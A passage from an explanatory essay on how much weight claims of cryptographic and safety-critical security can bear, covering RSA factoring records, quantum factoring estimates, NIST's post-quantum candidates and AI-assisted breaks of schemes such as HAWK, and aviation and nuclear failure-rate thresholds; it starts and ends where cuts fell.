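| RSA-130 | 430 bits | April 1996 | 1,000 MIPS-years | better algorithm |
| RSA-768 | 768 bits | December 2009 | almost 2,000 core-years | cheaper hardware, more machines |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years | newer processors, better engineering |
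| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years | software rewritten for graphics chips |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 30 GPU-years | the same, with a larger budget |

(A MIPS-year is a year's work at a million instructions a second. Some of the names count decimal digits and others count bits.)

Factoring RSA-768 took about 2^67 instructions, nearly 5,000 times as many as RSA-130. Both used broadly the same algorithm, the number field sieve, so the advance came mostly from cheaper hardware and a larger pool of machines. A later result gives a sense of how much the earlier switch from the quadratic sieve had helped. In July 2026, Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, which runs the quadratic sieve on modern graphics chips, factored a 512-bit number, apparently the largest ever factored with that method. The number field sieve had reached the same size in 1999, although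 few people had tried hard to push the older method in between.

According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the next large step used tens of thousands of machines for a few months. By the running-time formula, RSA-250 is about six times as hard as RSA-768, but it took only about a third more core-years, on processors with a slightly slower clock. Each core therefore did more than four times as much useful work per year. Some of that gain came from processors that do more in each clock cycle, and some from refinements to the method and well-chosen settings, but the published totals do not show how much came from each.

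Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, which would be about 8,000 core-years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, puts the work at 13.5 years on a single graphics chip (GPU), so one GPU replaced about 600 processor cores. The gain depended on both the chips and the software, which Lu adapted to them with the help of AI.

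Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, announced the next record. *RSA-896* (Weis 2026) credits the company's AI model Claude as a partner in the work. Claude adapted existing factoring software to GPUs, and the computation took ten days, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele 2026). It used up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs. The effort was 2.2 times that for RSA-260, close to the 2.6 times that the formula predicts, so once the software existed, the extra 34 bits required only a larger budget.

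None of the factoring records since 1996 needed a fundamentally new algorithm. In November 2026 a rumor spread that an AI company had found one that would factor large numbers quickly on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source. Those papers proved the running time of the number field sieve, which had depended on unproven assumptions. The result makes the running time of the known attack more certain, but it does not make the attack faster or rule out a better one.

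### The late arrival of 1024-bit factoring

A cost claim can also hold for longer than experts expect. After factoring RSA-768, Kleinjung and colleagues judged that a 1024-bit number would be about a thousand times harder to factor. They thought it "not unreasonable" to expect an academic team to do it within ten years, and advised users to abandon 1024-bit keys within three or four. They were confident that an open academic effort like theirs would not succeed within five years unless something dramatic happened in factoring, but they offered no assurance beyond that.

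The five-year forecast held, but the ten-year forecast failed. The record was 829 bits in early 2020 and still only 896 at the start of December 2026. Between 1999 and 2009, academics went from 512 to 768 bits, a task several thousand times harder. Over the next decade, they progressed to a task only six times harder. Their spending on computing hardly grew, and they probably had less reason to try, because standards bodies had already recommended dropping 1024-bit keys by the end of 2010.

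Public factoring records reflect what people with modest budgets chose to attempt and publish. Since the early 2000s, cryptographers had broadly agreed that a purpose-built machine costing well under a billion dollars could break a 1024-bit key in a year. An intelligence agency could have built one without outsiders hearing of it. The claim that "nobody can factor a 1024-bit number" may therefore have been false for two decades, because the richest attackers may have had the means to do it even though universities did not.

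By 2026 it was doubtful that factoring a 1024-bit RSA number was too expensive even for large companies. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that it takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. That would take 2,048 GPUs a little over five months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $16 million, not far above the $10 million that Blaze and colleagues assumed a big company could spend in 1995.

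In November 2026 Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, further reduced the computation needed to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves (Kovacs 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that computation fell by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion queries. A factor of 3.5 is less than two bits of security. It matters for a key that was already nearly within an attacker's means to break, but 2048-bit keys remain secure. Extrapolation from RSA-896 suggests that factoring one would take about 10^12 GPU-years.

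The attacker cannot obtain the queries with money alone. If they have to go to a device that answers a thousand a second, four billion queries take about 46 days, and the device's owner can stop the attack by limiting how many it answers.

### A known method without a machine

In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that a large quantum computer could use to factor a 2048-bit number in hours or days. Nobody has built such a computer. *New RSA number factored* says that existing quantum computers cannot factor even 21 without cheating.

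Better theoretical methods alone have cut the estimated size of the machine required 2,000-fold since 2019. Size is usually measured in physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives estimates of a billion qubits in 2012 and 20 million in 2019 for breaking a 2048-bit RSA key, on the same assumptions about the hardware. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, reduced the figure to under a million. According to Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, it had fallen to 100,000 by February 2026, and the Californian company Oratomic has since reduced it to 10,000.

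Comparing only the number of qubits overstates some of this progress. The 2019 estimate was 20 million qubits for eight hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. The 2025 estimate was a million qubits for up to a week, or up to 168 million qubit-hours. Gidney's 2025 design needs a much smaller machine, and a large machine is probably harder to obtain than a long run, but the design may use just as many qubit-hours.

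A cost claim compares the price of an attack with the attacker's budget. Engineers could estimate the price of the 1998 DES machine before anyone built it, from the chips on sale. Nobody can do this for a quantum computer that corrects its own errors on the scale needed to factor a 2048-bit number, because engineers have yet to show that they can make one. "Nobody can factor a 2048-bit number with a quantum computer" is therefore not a cost claim, although the algorithm is public and we can count the qubits and hours it needs.

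The claim is best read as two claims. The first is a cost claim, that factoring takes a certain number of qubits for a certain time. The second is that nobody yet knows how to build and run that many qubits, which is a gap in engineering knowledge, so a fifth kind seems unnecessary. Once somebody can quote a price for the machine, only the cost claim will remain, and the price may then fall as other hardware prices have.

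*Is RSA broken?* notes that NIST, in a report it finalized in October 2026, deprecates RSA of every size after 2030 and disallows it after 2035. Regulators are acting before an attack becomes affordable because a patient attacker can wait decades for a machine that can break RSA.

### The unit of cost

Comparing a cost with a budget also requires a common unit, and cryptographers use several. Bernstein gives an example from NIST's call for ciphers that can withstand quantum computers. The example concerns a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length, here 256 bits. A collision is a pair of different files with the same string, and an attacker who finds such a pair may be able to pass off one file as the other.

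In August 2016, NIST's draft put the difficulty of finding a collision at 128 bits for an ordinary computer and 80 bits for a quantum computer. The final version, in December, put it at 2^146 operations for an ordinary computer and gave quantum computers no advantage. The highest of these figures is 2^66 times the lowest, or about 70 billion billion times, although the hash function had not changed.

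The 128 refers to evaluations of the hash function, because finding a collision among 2^256 possible strings takes about 2^128 of them. The 146 refers to elementary logic operations, or gates. Each evaluation takes about 2^18 gates, which brings the total to about 2^146. The 80 presumably comes from a quantum algorithm that needs far fewer steps but an enormous memory. That algorithm may be more expensive than the ordinary one if the cost of the memory is included.

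Whether some schemes meet a security requirement depends on how the attacker's work is measured. NIST required every candidate to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key, and estimated that breaking AES-128 takes 2^143 gates. The designers of Kyber-512, a candidate that relies on problems about high-dimensional lattices, estimated that the best attack on it took 2^151 gates, a margin of 8 bits, but gave a range of 2^135 to 2^165. In 2022 NIST began to count the work of fetching data from memory, which it estimated added "something like 20 to 40 bits". This favors Kyber because the lattice attacks use vast amounts of memory, while a search for AES keys uses almost none.

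Bernstein, who helped design several competing schemes, objects that NIST never clearly defined the new measure and counted memory access as if every operation needed a fetch. The objection has force even if Kyber-512 is strong enough, because a requirement is hard to fail if its unit can change after the candidates have submitted their figures. Still, an estimate that includes memory is more realistic than one that ignores it. Memory was a practical limit for the RSA-768 team. Sieving suited many hundreds of separate computers, but the matrix step ran on clusters of closely linked machines and needed about a terabyte of memory at its peak. The team deliberately did about twice as much sieving as necessary to shrink the matrix, because it had plenty of computer time but little memory.

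## Claims that no one knows a method

Every estimate of the computing resources needed to break RSA, AES or Kyber is based on a published attack. Anyone who relies on such an estimate is therefore also making the no-known-method claim that people have looked for a more efficient attack and found none.

### Programs that exist but nobody can write

A claim that no one knows a method is about what people know rather than about mathematics. For example, a hash function turns a file into a string of n bits. Cryptographers call the function collision resistant if an attacker cannot find a collision, which is two different files that produce the same string. The obvious formal definition is that no efficient program outputs a collision.

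By that definition, no fixed hash function is collision resistant. An n-bit hash function has 2^n possible outputs, but there are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of n bits or fewer, so two of those strings, X and X′, must share an output. A short program can therefore output a collision almost instantly by printing X and X′. Cryptography Engineering's *A footnote on collision-resistance* gives a mock listing of such a program for SHA-512, a standard hash function, but leaves out most of the two strings because nobody knows them.

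Rogaway (2007) concluded in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that people who call a hash function collision resistant mean that no efficient algorithm "known to man" outputs a collision. This seems to put the claim outside mathematics, since a mathematical theory cannot depend on what people know.

Theorists usually avoid the problem by studying a large family of hash functions, each with its own public key, and choosing the key at random. A program would then have to store a collision for every possible key, and there are far too many keys. But everyday hash functions have no key. Rogaway considered whether SHA-1, a common standard at the time, might count as a random member of a family, with its fixed starting value as the key. But NIST never said it had chosen anything at random, and the starting value, which begins 67452301 EFCDAB89, does not look random.

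Rogaway's remedy was to change the theorems that rely on collision resistance. A typical theorem has the form "if an effective attack on some protocol exists, then an effective program for finding collisions exists." For a fixed hash function such a program always exists, so the theorem is true but useless. Rogaway asked theorists to give an explicit reduction instead, a recipe that turns any attack on the protocol into a program that finds collisions. With such a reduction, anyone who knows how to break the protocol also knows how to find a collision.

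Digital signatures are a simple example. To sign a long document, a signer usually hashes it and signs only the hash. Suppose an attacker's program A obtains signatures on documents of its choice and then forges one on a new document. If the new document has the same hash as one the signer has already signed, the two documents are a collision, and anyone can find it by comparing hashes. Otherwise A has forged a signature on a hash that the signer never signed, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. So

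P(A forges) ≤ P(C finds a collision) + P(B breaks the underlying scheme),

where C and B are programs that run A and examine the result. The proof says exactly how to write C and B, so anyone who has A can have them too.

In a stronger version, the recipe only has to run the attack, not read its code. This covers an attacker who has a sealed device that forges signatures, or a large program that nobody understands.

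Cryptanalysts can use a reduction to decide what to attack, though it does not show that finding collisions is hard. Many protocols can rely on the same hash function. If the reductions are correct, a failure to find collisions in it is evidence that all of them are secure, but one good method for finding collisions could endanger them all.

Someone who says that nobody knows a method has usually checked only published work. The IBM team that designed DES knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, by 1974 but kept it secret. Academic researchers did not publish the technique until around 1990. In the years between, an outsider who said that nobody knew such a technique would have been wrong, with no way to find out.

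### The proof that nobody has

Cryptographers would not have to rely on failed searches if they could prove that no faster attack exists. For nearly all ciphers in use, a general proof would require solving the P versus NP problem, the question of whether two sets of problems are the same. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

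Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all possible groups. If P equals NP, there is a polynomial-time method for this and for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

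Finding a cipher's key is one of these problems, because anyone with a message and its encrypted form can quickly test a proposed key. The one-time pad is an exception, because nothing identifies the right pad. A proof that a cipher with short keys resists every polynomial-time attack would therefore prove that P and NP differ. That question was still open on 3 December 2026, and Computational Complexity, a blog by two American computer scientists, advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

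A proof that P and NP differ would not show that any particular cipher is secure. It would show that some instances of certain problems become very hard to solve as they get larger. A cipher needs nearly all its keys to be hard to find at the length people use. RSA might be insecure even if P and NP differ, because nobody has shown that a fast way to factor numbers would also give a fast way to solve NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP.

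Mathematicians have proved weaker results of this type. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof concerns the permanent, a certain sum of products of the entries in an n × n table. The proof shows that any procedure that uses only additions and multiplications needs 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) of them to compute the permanent, which eventually exceeds any power of n. This covers procedures nobody has thought of yet, as a cryptographer would want. But a codebreaker can also manipulate individual bits, so the theorem does not protect any cipher.

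Two other results from the same autumn were methods that many capable people had failed to find in decades of work. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists an algorithm, found by OpenAI's AI, that multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. The schoolbook method takes n^3, and in 2024, after more than fifty years of improvements, the best exponent was about 2.37. Another algorithm refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture from around 2000 that a standard logic puzzle takes time exponential in its number of variables. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that this algorithm will never beat the programs people already use for such puzzles, and neither result threatens a cipher.

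### What a failed search proves

Suppose cryptanalysts study a cipher for two years and find no attack. Let p be the probability, before they start, that there is an attack people could realistically discover. (Without this restriction, Rogaway's collision-printing program would count as an attack on every hash function.) Let d be the probability that the cryptanalysts would find the attack if there is one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it exists although they did not find it is

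P(exists | not found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose the probability that a method exists is p = 0.5 before anyone searches for it. If a weak search, with a chance d = 0.3 of finding an existing method, finds none, the probability that one exists falls to 0.35/0.85, or 41 per cent. If a strong search, with d = 0.9, finds none, the probability falls to 0.05/0.55, or 9 per cent.

| Chance beforehand that an attack exists | After a weak search (d = 0.3) | After a strong search (d = 0.9) |
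|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% |

The starting probability that a design is weak matters as much as the search for weaknesses. If most designs of its type turn out to be weak, even a strong search that finds no weakness leaves about a 50% chance that the design has one.

A failed search multiplies the odds that an attack exists by 1 − d, where d is the chance that the search would have found an existing attack. Ten independent searches with d = 0.3 would multiply the odds by 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so an even chance would fall to about 3 per cent. Real searches are rarely independent, though. Cryptanalysts read the same papers and try the same techniques on each new cipher, so if one misses an attack, the others probably will too. A search by one mathematician from another field may therefore add more evidence than searches by ten more teams with the same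 training.

The hardest number to estimate is d, because we can count the years and papers that went into a search but not the attacks it missed. One way to estimate it is to track how often later work breaks schemes that earlier reviewers had passed. Another is to give the searchers schemes with known weaknesses and count how many of the weaknesses they find.

### The 69 candidates of 2017

NIST's competition for ciphers that can withstand quantum computers provides data for the first kind of estimate. NIST published 69 complete submissions in 2017, and Bernstein counted how many had been broken by 1 November 2023.

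| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and NIST selected them for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but NIST turned them down | 20 | 2 | 10% |

A scheme counts as broken if somebody has publicly shown that defeating it takes less work than finding an AES-128 key. If it was unclear how much work an attack would take, Bernstein counted the scheme as unbroken. He also ignored software errors and used the 2017 versions, without later repairs. Attackers had demonstrated breaks of 20 of the 33 broken schemes, some in only seconds. Breaking the other 13 would take an estimated 2^35 to 2^121 operations, depending on the scheme.

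Bernstein tested only the smallest keys that each team proposed, and larger keys may survive some of the attacks, which would lower the 48 per cent failure rate. But the count includes only attacks that people have found and published, so the true rate could be much higher.

Round 1 lasted a little over a year, and cryptanalysts broke 21 schemes in that time. If the 33 were all the breakable schemes, the chance that round 1 would expose a breakable scheme was 21/33, so d was 64 per cent. With p = 48 per cent, the formula then gives 25 per cent, which is the share of survivors that were later broken. These figures have to agree because they come from the same count, but the count does provide a realistic value for d. A year of public review by specialists found about two thirds of the breakable schemes, or fewer if some of the remaining 36 also have weaknesses.

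The schemes that NIST selected did worse than those it rejected. Bernstein calculates that someone choosing 28 of the 48 survivors at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of doing this badly, and suggests that NIST may have favored fast schemes over secure ones. However, the calculation treats each break as a separate event. Four of the ten selected schemes that were broken used the same kind of code and were broken together, and a single attack broke another two that were closely related. If we count each family once, the rates are 6 in 24 for the selected schemes and 2 in 20 for the rejected ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

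Another possible reason for the difference, which Bernstein also raises, is that cryptanalysts paid more attention to the schemes that NIST selected. If so, d was higher for those schemes, and the low failure rate among the others is partly due to neglect. A scheme may have no known attacks because it is strong or because few people have studied it.

Many of the survivors rely on related problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. One sufficiently good attack on lattice problems would therefore break a large number of them at once.

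### SIKE

NIST advanced SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, to a fourth round in July 2022, and researchers broke it a few weeks later. In SIKE, each of two parties chooses a secret path from one elliptic curve to another. Each also publishes where the path sends certain points, so that both can compute the same key. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that an attacker can work out the path from those points, and Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a similar attack. According to Bernstein, the attack on keys meant to be as strong as AES-128 took about ten minutes on one processor core. With better software, other researchers soon recovered a secret from much larger keys in 11 seconds.

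Longer keys could not have made SIKE secure, because the attack runs in polynomial time. RSA keys, by contrast, have weakened gradually, so users have had time to move to longer ones.

SIKE's basic design dated from 2011, so specialists had eleven years to find the weakness. The attack uses a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, in work on curves that was unrelated to cryptography. Most people who had tried to break SIKE were cryptographers, and apparently few of them knew the theorem or saw its relevance. The number of years was a poor measure of how thorough the search had been, because the people searching did not have the right tools.

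### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that Léo Ducas and three colleagues proposed in 2022. It starts with a simple lattice and disguises it, and an attacker who can work out how the disguised lattice matches the original can forge signatures. HAWK survived two years of review in a NIST competition, and in May 2026 it was the only lattice scheme to reach the third round. pqc-forum's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST as saying that HAWK needed "a more complete understanding" of its "relatively novel security assumptions".

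A year earlier, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a nontrivial symmetry of the disguised lattice could halve HAWK's bits of security. They had no way to find such a symmetry, so they said their work did not affect HAWK.

Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found a method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it.

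Straznickas and Weis describe the attack in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. HAWK does arithmetic with expressions built from ζ, a complex root of unity. Earlier attacks on related problems had used the operation that replaces ζ with 1/ζ, and Claude used the one that replaces ζ with −ζ. This operation gives a second lattice from the public key, with half as many dimensions as the first, and one of its shortest vectors reveals the missing symmetry.

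| Key size | Cost of the best attack before | Cost of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

HAWK-256 is a small version of HAWK that the designers offered as a target for attacks. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack on it should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger keys, meant for actual use, remain impractical to attack. However, HAWK-512 was supposed to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which NIST estimates takes 2^143 gates to break, and it now falls 35 bits short. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. Doubling the key size would restore the security but make HAWK too inefficient to compete.

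Experts disagreed about how much credit AI deserves. Cong Ling, a cryptographer at Imperial College London who had also been attacking HAWK, wrote that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" (quoted in Saarinen, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026). Ducas was more reserved, saying in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. Van Gent thought only "one modest step" had been missing.

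Other researchers were indeed close. Mureau and Pellet-Mary submitted their own attack, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026), on 30 July. Their attack and Claude's both repeatedly search for the shortest vector in a lattice, and the work this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For HAWK-512, a general method from 2023 needed up to 513 dimensions. Mureau and Pellet-Mary reduced this to 385, and Claude's attack needs 257. PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) mentions another team that attacked HAWK in a different way with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

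So Ducas seems right that people would probably have found a serious attack soon. But van Gent and Pulles had published the missing step as an open problem, and for more than a year no specialist solved it. An AI model then solved it in 60 hours, supervised by someone from outside the field.

HAWK also shows a weakness in the formula, which counts a search only as a success or a failure. In May 2026 the search for an attack on HAWK had failed, but it had produced several near misses and a description of what was missing. Someone who knew this should have thought an attack more likely than someone who knew only that two years of review had found none.

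Announced attacks can fail too. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues) described a polynomial-time attack that relied on four unproven assumptions and would have been as serious for HAWK as the 2022 attack was for SIKE. Saarinen implemented much of it in two days with the help of AI models and tested it on toy versions of HAWK. A key step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at size 8 and in none of 51 at size 16. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that one of the assumptions was wrong.

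### AI models as searchers

The attack on HAWK is a single success, and Anthropic published it because it was one of the strongest its model had found. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models more broadly, on 191 cryptographic schemes, most of them from NIST competitions. The models had two hours for each attempt and had to write a program that carried out the attack.

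For 142 of the schemes, Fluri and colleagues knew of no practical attack, apart from a few slow ones. Each model broke between 6 and 12 of these at full strength, and together they broke 14 different ones. Only two of the 14 had a flaw in their design:

- **SpoC** encrypts messages for small devices. If a message is empty, one version skips a scrambling step at the start. An attacker who requests two encryptions, one of them of an empty message, can work backwards to the full 128-bit key. Two models found this attack independently.
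- **KINDI** is one of the 69 submissions of 2017. Its designers left out a standard safety check to save time, and offered a proof that it was unnecessary. The proof says that only one ciphertext can produce a given key. This is false, and one model used slightly altered ciphertexts to recover the secret key.

The specifications of two more schemes left out something a secure program needs. The other ten breaks exploited bugs in the designers' software, such as a pointer error that made a hash function skip parts of the message. A correct program would resist those ten attacks, so the attacks don't show whether the schemes are sound.

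KINDI had gone unbroken since 2017, and Bernstein's count lists it that way. By the same criteria, the number of broken schemes would probably now rise to 34 of 69. NIST rejected KINDI after round 1, which fits the idea that some rejected schemes remained unbroken because few people studied them.

The remaining 49 schemes in the benchmark had known practical attacks, so they allow the second kind of estimate of d. The best model, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42 of them, or 86 per cent, and the weakest broke 65 per cent. With 16 hours for each scheme instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47, including SIKE, which took it almost nine hours. The extra time mostly helped the model finish attacks. Across the whole benchmark, it succeeded on 57 tasks that it had previously failed, and in about 49 of them it had already located the weakness in its two-hour attempt. Judging these schemes only by the failure of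 the shorter search would have overstated their security.

Rates of 86 or 96 per cent probably overestimate d for schemes with no known attack, because the known weaknesses are likely to be easier to find and the models may have read about them in training. Fluri and colleagues checked for this with AIMer, a signature scheme for which a new attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Some models recovered the secret by simpler methods when they had plenty of data, but none reproduced the new attack or succeeded with as little data as it needs.

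These rates also go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, broke only 9 of the same 49 schemes. If that model had found no flaw in a new cipher, the result would have been weak evidence that the cipher was sound, and of little use in predicting what a model released a year later could find.

### Schemes that have stood

No one has found a practical attack on some ciphers, despite extensive searching. NIST adopted AES in 2001, and few ciphers have received as much scrutiny. The best known attack on full AES-128, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts also attack weaker versions with fewer rounds. Fluri and colleagues report that the best attacks take about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. Claude has sped up one type of seven-round attack by a factor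 of at least 200, but the attack remains far from practical.

These partial results make the failure to break full AES more informative, because they show that researchers have techniques that work on this kind of cipher and that the resources those techniques need rise steeply with each added round. For most other schemes, we know only that nobody has reported an attack.

AES shows how strong the evidence can become after 25 years, but it is an example chosen in hindsight. It is famous partly because it survived, and someone who picked a new cipher at random in 2001 could not have counted on the same result. The failure rate among the 69 submissions is a better guide to a new scheme's chances.

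There is also still no known efficient method for solving the lattice problems behind ML-KEM, the standard that NIST developed from Kyber. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s helped inspire Shor's factoring algorithm, announced a fast quantum algorithm for a closely related problem. Three other researchers then published a proof that it does not work. Simon posted a revised version in October, but PostQuantum (2026) notes that the proof remained valid and that neither paper described a practical attack on ML-KEM.

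The evidence is harder to interpret for McEliece, an encryption scheme from 1978 that became part of an international standard in 2026. According to Saarinen, researchers published several new attacks on such schemes that year, but most would take more than 2^256 operations against the keys in the standard. Saarinen developed another attack with the help of AI and tried it on a set of public challenges. On a laptop, it took just over six minutes to find one key that would take about 2^252 steps to find by naive search. That challenge used unusual settings that suit the attack and differ from those in the standard. Another group has described a way to distinguish McEliece public keys from random data, and conjectures that it could lead to decrypting messages. The group could not test this from start to finish, and as of August 2026 Saarinen had found no convincing evidence for or against the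 conjecture.

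## Claims that the event is too rare to matter

A rare event can still happen, so a low-frequency claim depends on how good the estimate of the event's rate is and on whether the conditions behind that estimate will last.

### Thresholds

In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator ties the permitted frequency of an aircraft system failure to its severity.

| Effect of the failure | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
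|---|---|---|
| Slight loss of safety margin, discomfort | probable | 10^-3 to 10^-5 |
| Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | remote | 10^-5 to 10^-7 |
| Serious or fatal injury to a few people | extremely remote | 10^-7 to 10^-9 |
| Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type.

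The figure of 10^-9 goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore allowed system faults to cause at most 10^-7 such accidents per hour. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of 10^-9. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed under these rules have been acceptably safe in service. But it also requires, as a rule, that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and it does not accept a calculated 10^-9 if experience shows that the failure can occur.

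Nuclear targets for a large release of radioactive material are commonly between 10^-6 and 10^-7 per reactor per year. The aviation limit of 10^-9 is per flight hour, so the two can't be compared directly. An aircraft that flies 3,300 hours a year, with one failure condition at that limit, has a yearly risk of about 3 × 10^-6 from that condition alone, which is above the nuclear range.

### Counting, multiplying and judging

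The most direct way to estimate a rate is to count past events, but this requires deciding which past cases resemble the next one. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, part of the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman cited a count of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of the failures happened on the first few flights of a new design, so he thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 for rockets built with special care.

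The rate of a rare event is also hard to estimate because there are few cases to count. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists three accidents that melted the core of a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The world's reactors had by then run for about 15,000 reactor-years, so the rate was 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. The Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed risk assessment of American reactors, had predicted 1 in 20,000. But with only three events, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the predicted rate. The observed rate also depends on whether Fukushima counts as one event or three, since three reactors melted there.

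The Reactor Safety Study calculated its prediction from the probabilities of individual failures. Analysts list the combinations of failures that would cause an accident, multiply the probabilities within each combination and add up the results. They can then calculate rates far too low to measure by counting accidents. For example, two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent.

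Analysts using this method can leave out sources of risk. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the meltdown at Three Mile Island mainly to inadequate instruments in the control room, and Chernobyl to operators' actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. They conclude that when the study appeared, the risk of a meltdown was 4 to 10 times what the study predicted. The total risk was about 3 times the risk from known causes in early flights of the Atlas rocket, and about 10 times for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets.

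The other weakness is that failures can share a cause. A fire or a careless mechanic can disable two pumps at once, so the FAA asks designers to look for events that would disable several systems together. The problem is worse for software, because copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Engineers have tried to avoid this by having separate teams write different versions and using the output that most versions produce.

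Butler and Finelli show in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much a system's estimated failure probability depends on assuming that its software versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails with probability 10^-6 each time it runs, and the system fails if two of them fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability of system failure is about 3 × (10^-6)^2 per run, or about 10^-8 over an hour at one run per second. Without that assumption, they can only place the hourly probability between zero and about 1 per cent.

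In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this can happen even if the teams have no influence on each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but here they do so on one in 10,000.

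When people can neither count nor multiply, they use judgement. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

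All four estimates concern the same engines, yet the highest is at least a thousand times the lowest. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) says that expert judgement will inevitably continue to play a part in safety arguments, because much of the uncertainty comes from what people do not know. That seems right, but a judgement about a rare event can go uncorrected for years because the event hardly ever happens.

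### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If it fails each test with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still give a clean record 5 per cent of the time satisfies

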